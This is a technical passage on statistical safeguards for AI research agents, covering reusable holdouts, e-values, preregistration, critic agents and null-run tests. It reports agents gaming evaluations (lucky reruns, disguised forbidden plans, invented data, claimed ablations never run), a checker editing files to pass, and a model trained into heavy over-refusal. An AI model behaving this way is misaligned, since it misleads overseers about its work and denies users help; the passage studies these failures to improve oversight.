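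Dwork and colleagues show that the risk of a false positive from reusing held-out data depends on how much information the agent gets back. If an agent has received $k$ yes-or-no answers, there are at most $2^k$ possible histories, and each could have led it to a different final test. Multiplying the error probability of a single test by $2^k$ gives an upper bound on the error probability across all of them. After ten pass-or-fail answers there are 1,024 histories, so a final test at the 5 per cent level needs an effect of about 4.1 standard errors instead of 1.96. If the agent had instead received ten scores, each with 1,000 possible values, there would be $10^{30}$ histories, and the test would need an effect of nearly 12 standard errors. An evaluator that returns only "pass" or "fail" therefore allows a held-out set to be reused many more times.

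An agent learns even less from predictable answers. If it asks 100 questions and at most two of the answers are failures, only 5,051 sequences of answers are possible, and 4.4 standard errors are enough.

In *The reusable holdout* (*Science*, 2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm called Thresholdout, which controls the analyst's access to the held-out data. The analyst computes an average on the exploration data, and the algorithm compares it with the same average on the held-out data. If the two differ by less than a slightly randomized threshold, the algorithm returns the exploration average, so the analyst learns only that the two are close. Otherwise, it returns the held-out average with noise added.

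An agent might find that a feature is active on 30 per cent of exploration sentences about money. If the held-out figure is 29 per cent, the agent gets back 30 per cent. If it is 5 per cent, the agent gets back about 5 per cent and knows that the pattern was mostly luck. The noise in that answer hides how any single held-out sentence affected it. The method comes from *differential privacy*, a set of techniques for publishing facts about a group while revealing almost nothing about any member.

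Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on pure-noise data for which an ordinary reused holdout had given an apparent accuracy of over 63 per cent. Thresholdout reported the accuracy correctly to within its tolerance of about 4 percentage points. When they weakly linked 20 of the 10,000 attributes to the label, an analyst using Thresholdout could still find a good classifier.

The reusable holdout's protection eventually runs out. According to *The Generic Holdout*, the number of adaptive questions it can answer reliably grows in proportion to $n^2$ for a dataset of $n$ records, compared with $n$ for plain answers. The $n^2$ limit applies to questions on which the exploration data misled the analyst, and the algorithm can confirm many more that hold up. These are growth rates, not exact counts, and the experiment used sets of 10,000 independent records each. A benchmark of 56 target models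 with planted behaviours is far too small for the method.

Hardt considers preregistration too restrictive for modern data analysis and prefers the reusable holdout, which lets analysts adapt while an algorithm protects the held-out set from overfitting. If an agent can generate new prompts, it is easier to use a new set for each test. The reusable holdout is more useful for data that are hard to replace, such as a fixed collection of real user conversations.

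### Automated alignment researchers at Anthropic

The fullest working example of these safeguards comes from agents that devise training methods rather than audit or explain models. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each attempt, an agent trained the model for about 30 minutes and received a combined score on three to five public benchmarks. It then tried to beat that score. Searching for a high score raises the same selection problem as searching for an explanation.

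Before each training run, the agent wrote a short paper describing its method and the reasons for it. The system posted the paper unchanged alongside the score, so the agent could not invent a rationale after seeing the result (HARKing). One monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, and another rejected any method whose code did not match its paper. But the papers did not state what score would count as success, so writing one did not make the attempt a confirmatory test.

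Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark per problem hidden from the agents. The data belonged to another user account, and the operating system blocked the agents' processes from reading it. A separate evaluator loaded each trained model and returned only overall scores for the benchmarks the agents were allowed to optimise.

The hidden benchmarks differed from the visible ones in more than their prompts. The one for hallucination used a different dataset, and the one for prompt injection had the model use tools. The one for power seeking was a weaker check because it only used unseen games from the same benchmark. In a separate experiment, agents optimised a single jailbreak benchmark. The winning methods did not carry over to the others, and one trained model answered only 6 per cent of harmless prompts. New prompts from the same benchmark would probably not have revealed these failures.

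For all ten problems, the top method on the visible benchmarks beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. If the methods made no difference, that would happen about once in 1,000 tries. Chen and colleagues then used the hidden benchmarks to choose among the leading methods for further testing, which turned those benchmarks into validation sets, so the winners' scores on them were no longer unbiased evidence. For the final test they used Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, which they had not used to select methods. The chosen methods did better than no training for almost every problem and conversation length.

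In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 ways to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best one closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. Petri supplied the score that the agent was optimising, so it could not also serve as the held-out test, and the 65 per cent is the best of many attempts.

Audits of lower-ranked methods raise doubts about the gains from the last part of the search. On deception, where lower Petri scores are safer, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4 and the winner scored 5.7. On prompt injection, the untrained model scored 8.7, the middle method 2.5 and the winner 2.1. Between the middle and the top of the leaderboard, the agents may have been fitting noise or quirks of the visible benchmarks, or Petri may be too coarse to detect the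 improvement. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of two problems and leave the question open.

They also warn that each reported score on the visible benchmarks is the best of roughly 150 and is therefore too high. This matters most for the comparison with 28 human researchers, who submitted 30 ideas and could not revise them after seeing results. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the deception gap and the humans 20 per cent. But the agents' figure averages the best method from each of several runs, while the humans' figure averages all six human ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea by only 20 per cent. Even if every idea were equally good, the best of 150 scores would be expected to exceed the true value by 2.65 standard deviations of the noise, and the best of six by only 1.27.

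One of the study's pass marks was too lenient. A method failed the check on general abilities only if the trained model's 95 per cent interval lay entirely below the untrained model's, so a method could lower a score by 11 points and still pass. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten reported methods, which is very unlikely to be chance, and fell by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, but every method passed. A pass mark of "no significant harm" is easier to meet with fewer prompts, so a team should instead set the largest loss it will accept and require evidence that the true loss is smaller.

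After the runs, a monitor read all 1,601 transcripts and flagged 39 (2.4 per cent) for attempted cheating. In 26, the agent had run the same model again, hoping for a higher score by chance. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Other agents copied the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan. Only one flagged method, a lucky rerun, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result. A limit on scoring attempts would have stopped most of these attempts to cheat without a monitor.

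The 2.4 per cent includes only the cheating that the monitor caught. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of it, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning. The figure also excludes ordinary selection, since keeping the best of 150 methods was within the rules.

### Multiplying evidence with e-values

A confirmation test with a fixed number of prompts is awkward for an agent that tends to keep testing until the answer is clear. If the agent computes an ordinary p-value after each of ten equal batches and stops as soon as one is below 0.05, it will report an effect about 19 per cent of the time when none exists.

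An *e-value* avoids this problem. It is a measure of evidence that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 when there is no effect. A large e-value is therefore unlikely to arise by chance. For example, when there is no effect, an e-value of 20 or more occurs at most 5 per cent of the time, because a higher frequency would push the expected value above 1.

An e-value works like the winnings from a fair bet. A gambler who starts with one dollar and stakes everything on each of a series of fair bets has an expected total of one dollar, even if they choose each bet after seeing earlier results and stop whenever they like. An agent can likewise multiply e-values from successive tests and stop at any time, provided each e-value has an expected value of at most 1 given everything the agent has already seen. The chance that the product ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$,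 so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5 per cent.

In the French example, the researcher could start at 1 and multiply by $0.85/0.70\approx1.21$ for each pair the explanation gets right and by $0.15/0.30=0.5$ for each failure. If the true success rate is 70 per cent, the expected multiplier is $0.70\times1.21+0.30\times0.5=1$. Sixteen successes in a row would take the product past 20 and end the test. If the true rate is 85 per cent, the test would take about 50 pairs on average, half as many as the fixed test used.

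Huang and colleagues built this method into POPPER (2025), a system in which agents test hypotheses about biology and social science on ordinary datasets. One agent designs a test that could count against the hypothesis, and another runs it and returns a p-value. POPPER converts each p-value $p$ into an e-value $e=\kappa p^{\kappa-1}$, where $\kappa$ is between 0 and 1 and fixed in advance. The published example is consistent with $\kappa=0.5$, which gives $e=1/(2\sqrt p)$.

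That example tests the hypothesis that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, an immune protein. The first test gave a p-value of 1 and reduced the running total from 1 to 0.5. The second gave 0.0088, which raised the total to 2.67. The third produced no result and, judging by the published totals, halved the total again. The fourth gave 0.00047 and brought the total to 30.8, well above the 10 required for an error rate of 10 per cent.

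The conversion is strict, since a single test would need a p-value of 0.0025 to reach 10. But it ensures that one lucky result among many failures counts for little. If thirteen tests each had a p-value of 0.5 and one had 0.05, the product of their converted values would be about 0.025.

Huang and colleagues measured the error rate by shuffling the columns of each dataset so that no hypothesis was true. The table gives the percentage of these false hypotheses that each version accepted. The target was 10 per cent. DiscoveryBench is a collection of research questions from six fields, and the table's other two columns concern genes that affect immune proteins.

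| Version | DiscoveryBench | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.3 | 8.2 | 8.5 |
| Without the relevance check | 13.4 | 34.0 | 30.0 |
| With Fisher's method of combining p-values | 31.1 | 26.4 | 17.3 |
| With Claude 3.5 Haiku | 23.0 | 78.0 | not tested |

The full system came close to its target and accepted 58 to 64 per cent of the true hypotheses. The other rows show how much the results depend on the agents. The system uses the same formula to combine evidence with Haiku as with Sonnet, but the guarantee fails if the agents break its assumptions.

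One assumption is that if the main hypothesis is false, every test of it should find nothing. Without the relevance check, agents ran tests that could succeed for unrelated reasons. Comparing the feature's activation on informal French and on English would be the same mistake, because any feature for French would pass. The check is done by a language model and is somewhat lenient. It rated 85 per cent of a sample of tests as strongly relevant, while human reviewers rated 77 per cent that way.

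Another assumption is that each p-value is valid given what the agent already knows. The POPPER agent that designs each test sees only column names and descriptions, so it cannot pick a test because the data look promising. But the agent that runs the test inspects the data, cleans them and chooses a statistical method. It could try several methods and return the best p-value, which would reintroduce forking paths within a single e-value. In an analysis of POPPER's failures, the most common cause was misreading p-values, at 36 per cent. An agent that remembers published results from the same data would also break this assumption.

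An agent may stop testing at any time, but it may not drop a test from the product after seeing the result, or discard a whole run and start again. An interpretability agent could meet the other conditions more easily than POPPER can, because it can write new prompts for every test and run them through a fixed script.

Scores from a judge need more care, because their behaviour when there is nothing to find is not known in advance. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) uses such scores to decide at each step whether to stop an agent's run. It uses past runs with known outcomes to estimate the evidence, and sets the alarm threshold from a separate group of successful runs instead of using $1/\alpha$. At least 59 successful runs are needed to be 95 per cent confident that false alarms stay below 5 per cent.

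### Preregistering for a model not yet released

Ordinary preregistration is hard to verify when a language model does the measuring, because a researcher can run a released model in private, reword the prompt until the result looks right, and then preregister that version. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose that researchers develop the analysis on current models, then publicly commit to the prompts, settings, statistical tests and a rule for which future models are eligible. They then run the analysis on the first eligible model released after that date, so they cannot have tuned the prompts to it beforehand.

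Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with no real effect, using 20 models and 11 combinations of prompt and settings. In one task, models judged whether peer reviews from 2020, before public chatbots, were written by AI. In the other, they judged which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories. When a combination produced a false effect on one model, it did not produce one on the next in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries. The team also preregistered its own experiment. Seven combinations had produced a false effect on the last model before the preregistration, and six of them did not produce one on the next model, Grok 4.20.

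In the diary test, 73 per cent of the false effects disappeared on the next model, only slightly more than the 69 per cent expected if every answer were a coin toss. A combination counted as a false effect if the model chose the second day for at least 53 of 100 diaries, which a fair coin would do 31 per cent of the time. The false effects that carried over also show that testing on a new model does not replace a strict pass mark. Four of the six models released after the preregistration could still produce a false effect under at least one combination, so most of the protection comes from committing to a single analysis.

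A researcher who preregistered on a random day would have waited a median of only about ten days for the next eligible model from the four developers in the study. Thomas and colleagues favour a public registry because a researcher could otherwise preregister many analyses privately and reveal only the one that worked.

An auditing team could apply this method to its judge by freezing the transcripts, scoring instructions and pass mark, then scoring with the next eligible model. This would guard against instructions tuned to one judge, but not against a bias that old and new models share. The method is less useful for the target model. A team can test a general claim on the next release, such as that models leak to the press when they have a list of reporters. But an explanation of head 9.9 in GPT-2 Small applies only to that model, and a developer deciding whether to release a model needs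 evidence about that model rather than its successor.

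## Checks by other agents and by null cases

A confirmation test protects one hypothesis at a time, and someone has to design it. Tan (2025), in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, argued that agents could already run interpretability experiments and that the bottleneck had become reviewing and trusting them. One response is to give the checking to other agents. What such a checker can find depends on what it does:

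| Check | Errors it can catch | Errors it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Review the report | Conclusions that outrun the stated evidence, unsuitable methods | Anything the report omits |
| Read the code and log | Claimed experiments missing from the code, undisclosed choices, dropped results | Faults that appear only when the code runs |
| Rerun the experiment | Broken code, numbers that no one can reproduce | Findings that hold only for the original prompts |
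| Test a new prediction | Chance findings, explanations fitted to the original prompts | Faults that old and new prompts share |

Only the last two checks produce new evidence, and a rerun may produce very little. For example, rerunning the sentences from the head 9.9 run would confirm the numbers, but testing the agent's claim that the head responds only to humans would require new sentences about companies.

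### Goodfire's three critics

Goodfire uses critic agents in three ways. One reads the finished output and lists errors, flaws in the method and other limitations. Another monitors the running experiment and can intervene when the agent takes a shortcut, such as inventing data to get around a bug. A third answers the researcher's questions about a session in progress. In Goodfire's example, GPT-5 read a session's transcripts and found an error in experiment code that Claude Sonnet 4 had written.

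A live critic can stop an agent from building on invented data, but a critic that sees only the final write-up may not detect that the data were invented. All three still mainly read what another agent has produced, so they belong in the first two rows of the table. Goodfire gives no detection or false alarm rates for any of them.

*DISCERN* (2026), a benchmark on ordinary datasets, suggests that agents find checking hard. They had to verify analyses that contained confounding factors and misleading tools, and they earned a perfect score in 34.2 per cent of evaluations. A perfect score required more than finding the main error, so this figure is not a detection rate. Across the benchmark, agents also lost marks for rejecting sound data.

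### MechEvalAgent on 30 projects

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, had agents run the code they were checking. Their system, MechEvalAgent, applies checklists of pass-or-fail items to interpretability projects under three headings:

- *Coherence* covers whether the plan, code, results and conclusions agree, whether the effect is more than negligible, and whether the project reports any uncertainty.
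- *Reproducibility* covers whether the code runs and whether the same model, in a fresh session and without the report, gets results within 5 per cent of the original.
- *Generalisability* covers whether the finding holds on a new model and on new data, and whether any new method works on a similar task.

They tried it on ten attempts by agents to replicate published work, ten agent projects on open questions such as how a model represents sarcasm, and ten repositories written by human researchers. One human expert worked through the same checklists for each project.

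The human reviewers recorded 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of them (77 per cent) and reported 51 others. Nobody had planted known errors, so the 77 per cent measures agreement with the reviewers. The experts, who also co-wrote the study, rated the system's assessments above 4.7 out of 5, which suggests most of the 51 extra failures were real.

The overlap gives a rough estimate of how many failures both searches missed. If the searches were independent and every failure was real, the total number of failures would be about $87\times118/67\approx153$. Together they found 138, so about 15 would remain. Failures that are hard for a person to spot are probably often hard for an agent too, in which case the number missed is larger.

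MechEvalAgent found some of the errors only by rerunning the work. In a project on acronyms, the research agent reported a correlation of 0.66, while the rerun gave 0.72. The research agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so, and the human reviewer had not noticed. This choice made the result look worse, so it was not selection in the agent's favour. In another project, the research agent wrote that the evidence "strongly supports" its circuit, although the circuit on its own retained −4.2 per cent of the model's performance.

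Tan also describes agents that claimed to have run *ablations*, experiments that remove a component to see what changes, when their code contained none. Others claimed causal validation but ran checks that were not causal, including one that only looked up whether a component was on the list the agent had started with. Tan does not say how often this happened. The nearest figure comes from Bai and colleagues, who found that 23.3 per cent of projects failed the check that the code carried out every step of the plan. A repository published by human researchers, on erasing concepts from language models, also lacked the code for two experiments that its paper reports, though the researchers may have run them and not released the scripts.

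Versions of MechEvalAgent that could read only the report, or read the code without running it, agreed with the human experts about 45 per cent of the time on average, where chance agreement would be 50 per cent. The full system agreed more than 80 per cent of the time. The restricted versions gave too many projects failing marks. Part of the gap arises because many test items concern whether code runs, and an agent that cannot run it has to guess. Reading can help a great deal with other errors, as the earlier experiment on detection from logs showed.

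The checklists are weaker against forking paths. No item covers how many analyses the agent tried and dropped. The code has to match the final version of the plan, so an agent that rewrote its plan after seeing the results could still pass. For generalisability, the checker may try up to three alternative models or datasets, and one successful example is enough to pass. If a false finding had a 20 per cent chance of seeming to hold in each new setting, it would pass within three attempts 49 per cent of the time. MechEvalAgent missed the clearest case of selective reporting that Bai and colleagues describe. A research agent presented a neuron's score of +0.13 as a general result, and a human reviewer noticed that it came from a single translation task.

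### Swapping attention heads

An explanation can also be tested without a reviewer's opinion or a published answer. Haklay and colleagues reason that if two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the target model's predictions.

A head has one set of weights that determines which tokens it attends to (KQ) and another that determines what information it passes on (OV). Haklay and colleagues swap each set separately between two heads and compare the model's next-token predictions before and after. They measure the change with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when the predictions are identical, and average the two results:

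$$\text{dist}(h_1,h_2)=\tfrac12\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}}+\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}}\right).$$

The agent has already sorted the heads into groups whose members supposedly share a function. For each head, let $a$ be its average distance to the rest of its group and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other group. The head's *silhouette score* is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, which is positive when the head is closer to its own group than to any other. The score for a grouping is the average over all heads.

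| Circuit | Random groups | Human experts | Agent, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 9.9's circuit in GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Same task in Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 |

The agent beat random grouping on every circuit but fell short of the experts, although the gap on coloured objects was negligible. Groupings with higher scores tended to agree better with the published ones. The rank correlation was 0.74 for head 9.9's circuit but only 0.03 for the same task in Pythia-160M, so the score does not always predict agreement with the human answers.

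The test has a large gap because it scores only the grouping, not the description. An agent that sorted the heads perfectly would get the same score even if it gave every group the wrong function. The test could not have caught the claim that head 9.9 responds only to humans. Two heads that hardly affect the output will also look interchangeable, even if their functions differ. Haklay and colleagues call the test a proof of concept, and they applied it only to attention heads, using 40 examples of each task.

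They also suggest using the score to choose the most coherent grouping from several runs. This is reasonable, but the chosen grouping's score is then the highest of several, so the researcher should repeat the swaps on new examples before reporting it.

### The dead salmon

All the checks so far start from a particular finding. We can also test the process that produced the finding by running it on a *null case*, where there is nothing to find.

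*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 neuroscience demonstration. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ostensibly asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that predicted the emotional content of the photographs, because it did not correct for the number of places tested.

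Interpretability has similar cases. Méloux and colleagues cite earlier findings that maps of which parts of an input matter can still look plausible when the network's weights have been randomised, and that sparse autoencoders can find apparently meaningful features in untrained networks. In their own example, they gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a randomised copy of BERT, an early language model from Google. Several patterns in its activations correlated significantly with whether the review was positive. A *probe*, a simple classifier trained on the activations, also predicted the review's sentiment better than chance.

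Their remedy is to compare the trained network with many randomised ones. The researcher applies the same method to $B$ randomised networks and counts how many, $r$, score at least as high as the trained network. The p-value is

$$\hat p=\frac{1+r}{B+1}.$$

The test used 20 randomised networks on three probing tasks. In the sentiment task, which used 1,000 sentences, every layer of the trained BERT clearly beat random guessing, but none differed significantly from the randomised networks. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers differed significantly. In the third task, a probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. The model's final layers beat the randomised versions by about 25 standard deviations, so strong findings can pass the test.

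With 20 randomised networks, the smallest possible p-value is $1/21\approx0.048$, so a layer is significant at the 0.05 level only if it beats all 20. No layer could survive a Bonferroni correction for BERT's 12 layers, which would require at least 239 randomised networks. The negative result for sentiment may therefore partly reflect a weak test, and Méloux and colleagues did see the trained network outperform the randomised ones in later layers.

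The BERT result also differs from the salmon result in that the probe detects real information. A randomised network still turns different words into different activations, so a probe can presumably learn that reviews containing "awful" tend to be negative, even though training did not put that information there. A null case can thus catch a mistaken interpretation as well as a chance pattern. More data would not have corrected the mistake in this case.

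### Including the agent in the null run

Méloux and colleagues randomised the network but kept the analysis fixed. To measure forking paths, the null run has to include the agent, from its first look at the data to its final report. The right null case depends on the claim:

| Null case | What it removes | What a finding would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised weights | Everything the network learned | The inputs, architecture or method can produce the finding without training |
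| Shuffled labels or activations | The link between the input and what the agent has to explain | The agent reports patterns in noise |
| Unmodified model | The planted behaviour | The auditing agent reports behaviours that nobody planted |

Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, ran a complete agent on shuffled data, using ordinary datasets instead of target models. The agent, built on GPT-5.2-Codex, was given 11 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, and answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). For each dataset, they ran the agent 100 times on the real data and 100 times on data with every column shuffled separately.

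Five of the 11 datasets gave an average answer above 50 that was clearly different from the answers on shuffled data, and five gave an average below 50. The other dataset, about Californian schools, averaged 55.8, but its real and shuffled answers overlapped by 28 per cent. A mortgage dataset in the first group had a lower average, 53.5, but an overlap of only 10 per cent. Someone who looked only at the averages would have trusted the schools result more, although it was less reliable. A single run could produce a "yes" for any of the 11 datasets.

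On some shuffled datasets, the agent still reported a strong relationship. It had either misunderstood statistical significance or tried several tests and based its answer on the lowest p-value. Rewolinski and colleagues do not report how often each happened.

Null tests need some adjustments for interpretability agents. A randomised language model writes gibberish, so an agent that sees its output may detect the problem and behave more cautiously than usual. Shuffled activations are harder to recognise. If the agent writes its own sentences, the software could return a random activation from the feature's real range for each new sentence, and the same number whenever the agent repeats one. The agent must also be allowed to report that it found no pattern, or it will produce a "finding" in every null run. The agent that studied head 9.9 did not have this option.

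For an audit, an unmodified model can have real quirks. Someone must retest whatever the agent reports before counting it as false.

### How many null runs are enough

The bound on false positives in the saboteur audit, which had only two benign models, also applies to null runs. If an agent reports nothing in $n$ of them, the researcher can be 95 per cent confident that its false positive rate is below 5 per cent when

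$$0.95^n\le0.05,\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95}\approx58.4,$$

which takes 59 clean runs. If the agent does report something, the researcher needs more runs, but has to fix the number and the pass mark in advance:

| False findings allowed | Null runs needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59 |
| 1 | 93 |
| 2 | 124 |
| 5 | 208 |

An agent whose true rate of false findings is 2 per cent would pass the shortest test, 59 runs with no false findings, only 30 per cent of the time. It would pass a test of 208 runs that allows five false findings about 76 per cent of the time. At the $1.68 per run that Miao and colleagues paid, 59 runs would cost about $100 and 208 about $350, not including the cost of running the target model.

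Each run needs its own randomisation. If all 59 use the same shuffled data, they show only how the agent behaves on that one shuffle, which may or may not contain a striking pattern by chance. The bound applies only to the agent, prompt and kind of null case tested.

A method that rejects every null case can still be wrong about real ones. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tests a common method for sparse autoencoder features, which labels each feature with the next token that is most over-represented when the feature is active. The method accepted none of 16 null features, such as random directions and scrambled copies of real features. By the calculation above, its false positive rate could still be as high as 17 per cent. The researchers then removed strongly labelled real features from the model and checked whether its predictions got worse specifically for the labelled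 token. This happened for 45 per cent of them, compared with 0.5 per cent of control features that were about as active. The labels therefore carry information, but the test gave no causal support for more than half of them. Some of those may still be right, because other parts of the model can compensate for a missing feature.

### When the checker shares the agent's blind spots

A checker built on the same model as the agent may make the same mistakes. MechEvalAgent's replications use the same model by design. A different developer's model may not be independent either, since the Claude and GPT models in the study by Haklay and colleagues had both memorized the published account of head 9.9's circuit.

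Shared blind spots can remove most of the benefit of a second check. MechEvalAgent missed 23 per cent of the errors that humans found. Two independent checkers with that miss rate would both miss about 5 per cent of errors, while two with identical blind spots would still miss 23 per cent.

The problem is much smaller when the checker collects new data. If it puts a new sentence through GPT-2, the activation does not depend on what the checker believes. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* therefore recommends using even the same agent as a critic, provided it runs checks that the conclusion should fail if it is wrong. The checker can still choose an uninformative sentence or misread the result. Citing POPPER's error analysis, the same paper notes that an agent can find a significant link between genetic variants and a gene's activity in one type of immune cell and wrongly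 take it as evidence of regulation. A different model is most useful for designing the test and interpreting the result. A team can directly measure how much two models' blind spots overlap by planting errors in reports and counting how many both models miss.

### When a sound analysis was chosen for its result

Review cannot catch an analysis that is defensible on its own but that the agent chose because of its result. In the persona experiment, most reports passed review by a different company's model, although the agents had reached opposing conclusions. Other agents had already critiqued the reports, which were then revised. This may have removed visible flaws without correcting for how the analyses were selected. The AI reviewer agreed with the majority of human experts on 28 of 40 reports. A stricter reviewer would not have solved the problem, because the flaw was in how the agents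 chose which analysis to report.

Reading the code helps only partly. Rewolinski and colleagues gave a supervising agent the answer and code from each run and asked it to estimate how many of 100 slightly different analyses would give a more positive answer. Its estimates correlated with the true figure at 0.34 on real data and at only 0.18 on shuffled data, where there was nothing to find.

The objection therefore applies to the first two checks in the table, and a plain rerun of the chosen analysis has the same weakness. A new prediction avoids this weakness for the same reason that a confirmation test does. Null runs avoid it differently. The agent makes its choices again in each run, so any tendency to pick favourable results adds to the count of false findings.

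### Retrying until the critic approves

An agent that revises its report until a critic approves it adds another round of selection. Suppose a critic approves 80 per cent of true findings and 20 per cent of false ones, and half the findings are true. After a single review, an approved finding has an 80 per cent chance of being true. If the agent may submit each finding up to five times and the verdicts are independent, the critic eventually approves nearly all the true findings and 67 per cent of the false ones. An approved finding then has only a 60 per cent chance of being true. Detailed feedback could make this worse, because the agent could learn from it which weaknesses to hide.

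Some revisions improve the evidence. If a critic objects that the agent used only 20 examples and the agent runs the full dataset, the second report deserves more trust. Revision does harm when the agent switches analyses or rewrites the justification until the critic has no more objections. The checker can also be at fault. In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the files it was checking to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to files and tracked every change.

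A team can limit the number of submissions, log every one, and give the final check to a critic whose feedback the agent has never seen. It can also restrict what the agent learns from each attempt. Madras and colleagues do this in DISCO, their method for finding patterns in a target model's behaviour. DISCO accumulates an e-value for each hypothesis over batches of new queries, but the part that decides what to test next sees only which broad band the e-value is in. Testing of a hypothesis stops once its e-value reaches an upper limit or its rounds run out.

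DISCO also corrects for every hypothesis the agent tests. In the basic form of the correction, if the agent tests $K$ hypotheses and reports $k$ of them with a false discovery rate of at most 10 per cent, each reported finding needs an e-value of at least $10K/k$. With 20 hypotheses, a single finding needs an e-value of at least 200, while five findings need at least 40 each. If the agent rewords a rejected claim and submits it as a new one, $K$ goes up and every finding needs stronger evidence.

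Repeated review can also be too strict. MechEvalAgent runs each evaluation three times and passes an item only if all three runs pass it. If the critic described above gave three independent verdicts, this rule would pass 0.8 per cent of false findings but only 51 per cent of true ones. When Bai and colleagues used a majority vote instead, agreement with the human experts rose to 89.4 per cent.

A null run can measure the combined effect of the agent and critic if the critic and all the retries stay in the pipeline. The researcher counts the findings that the critic eventually approves. Fifty-nine null runs with no approved findings would bound the combined false positive rate at 5 per cent.
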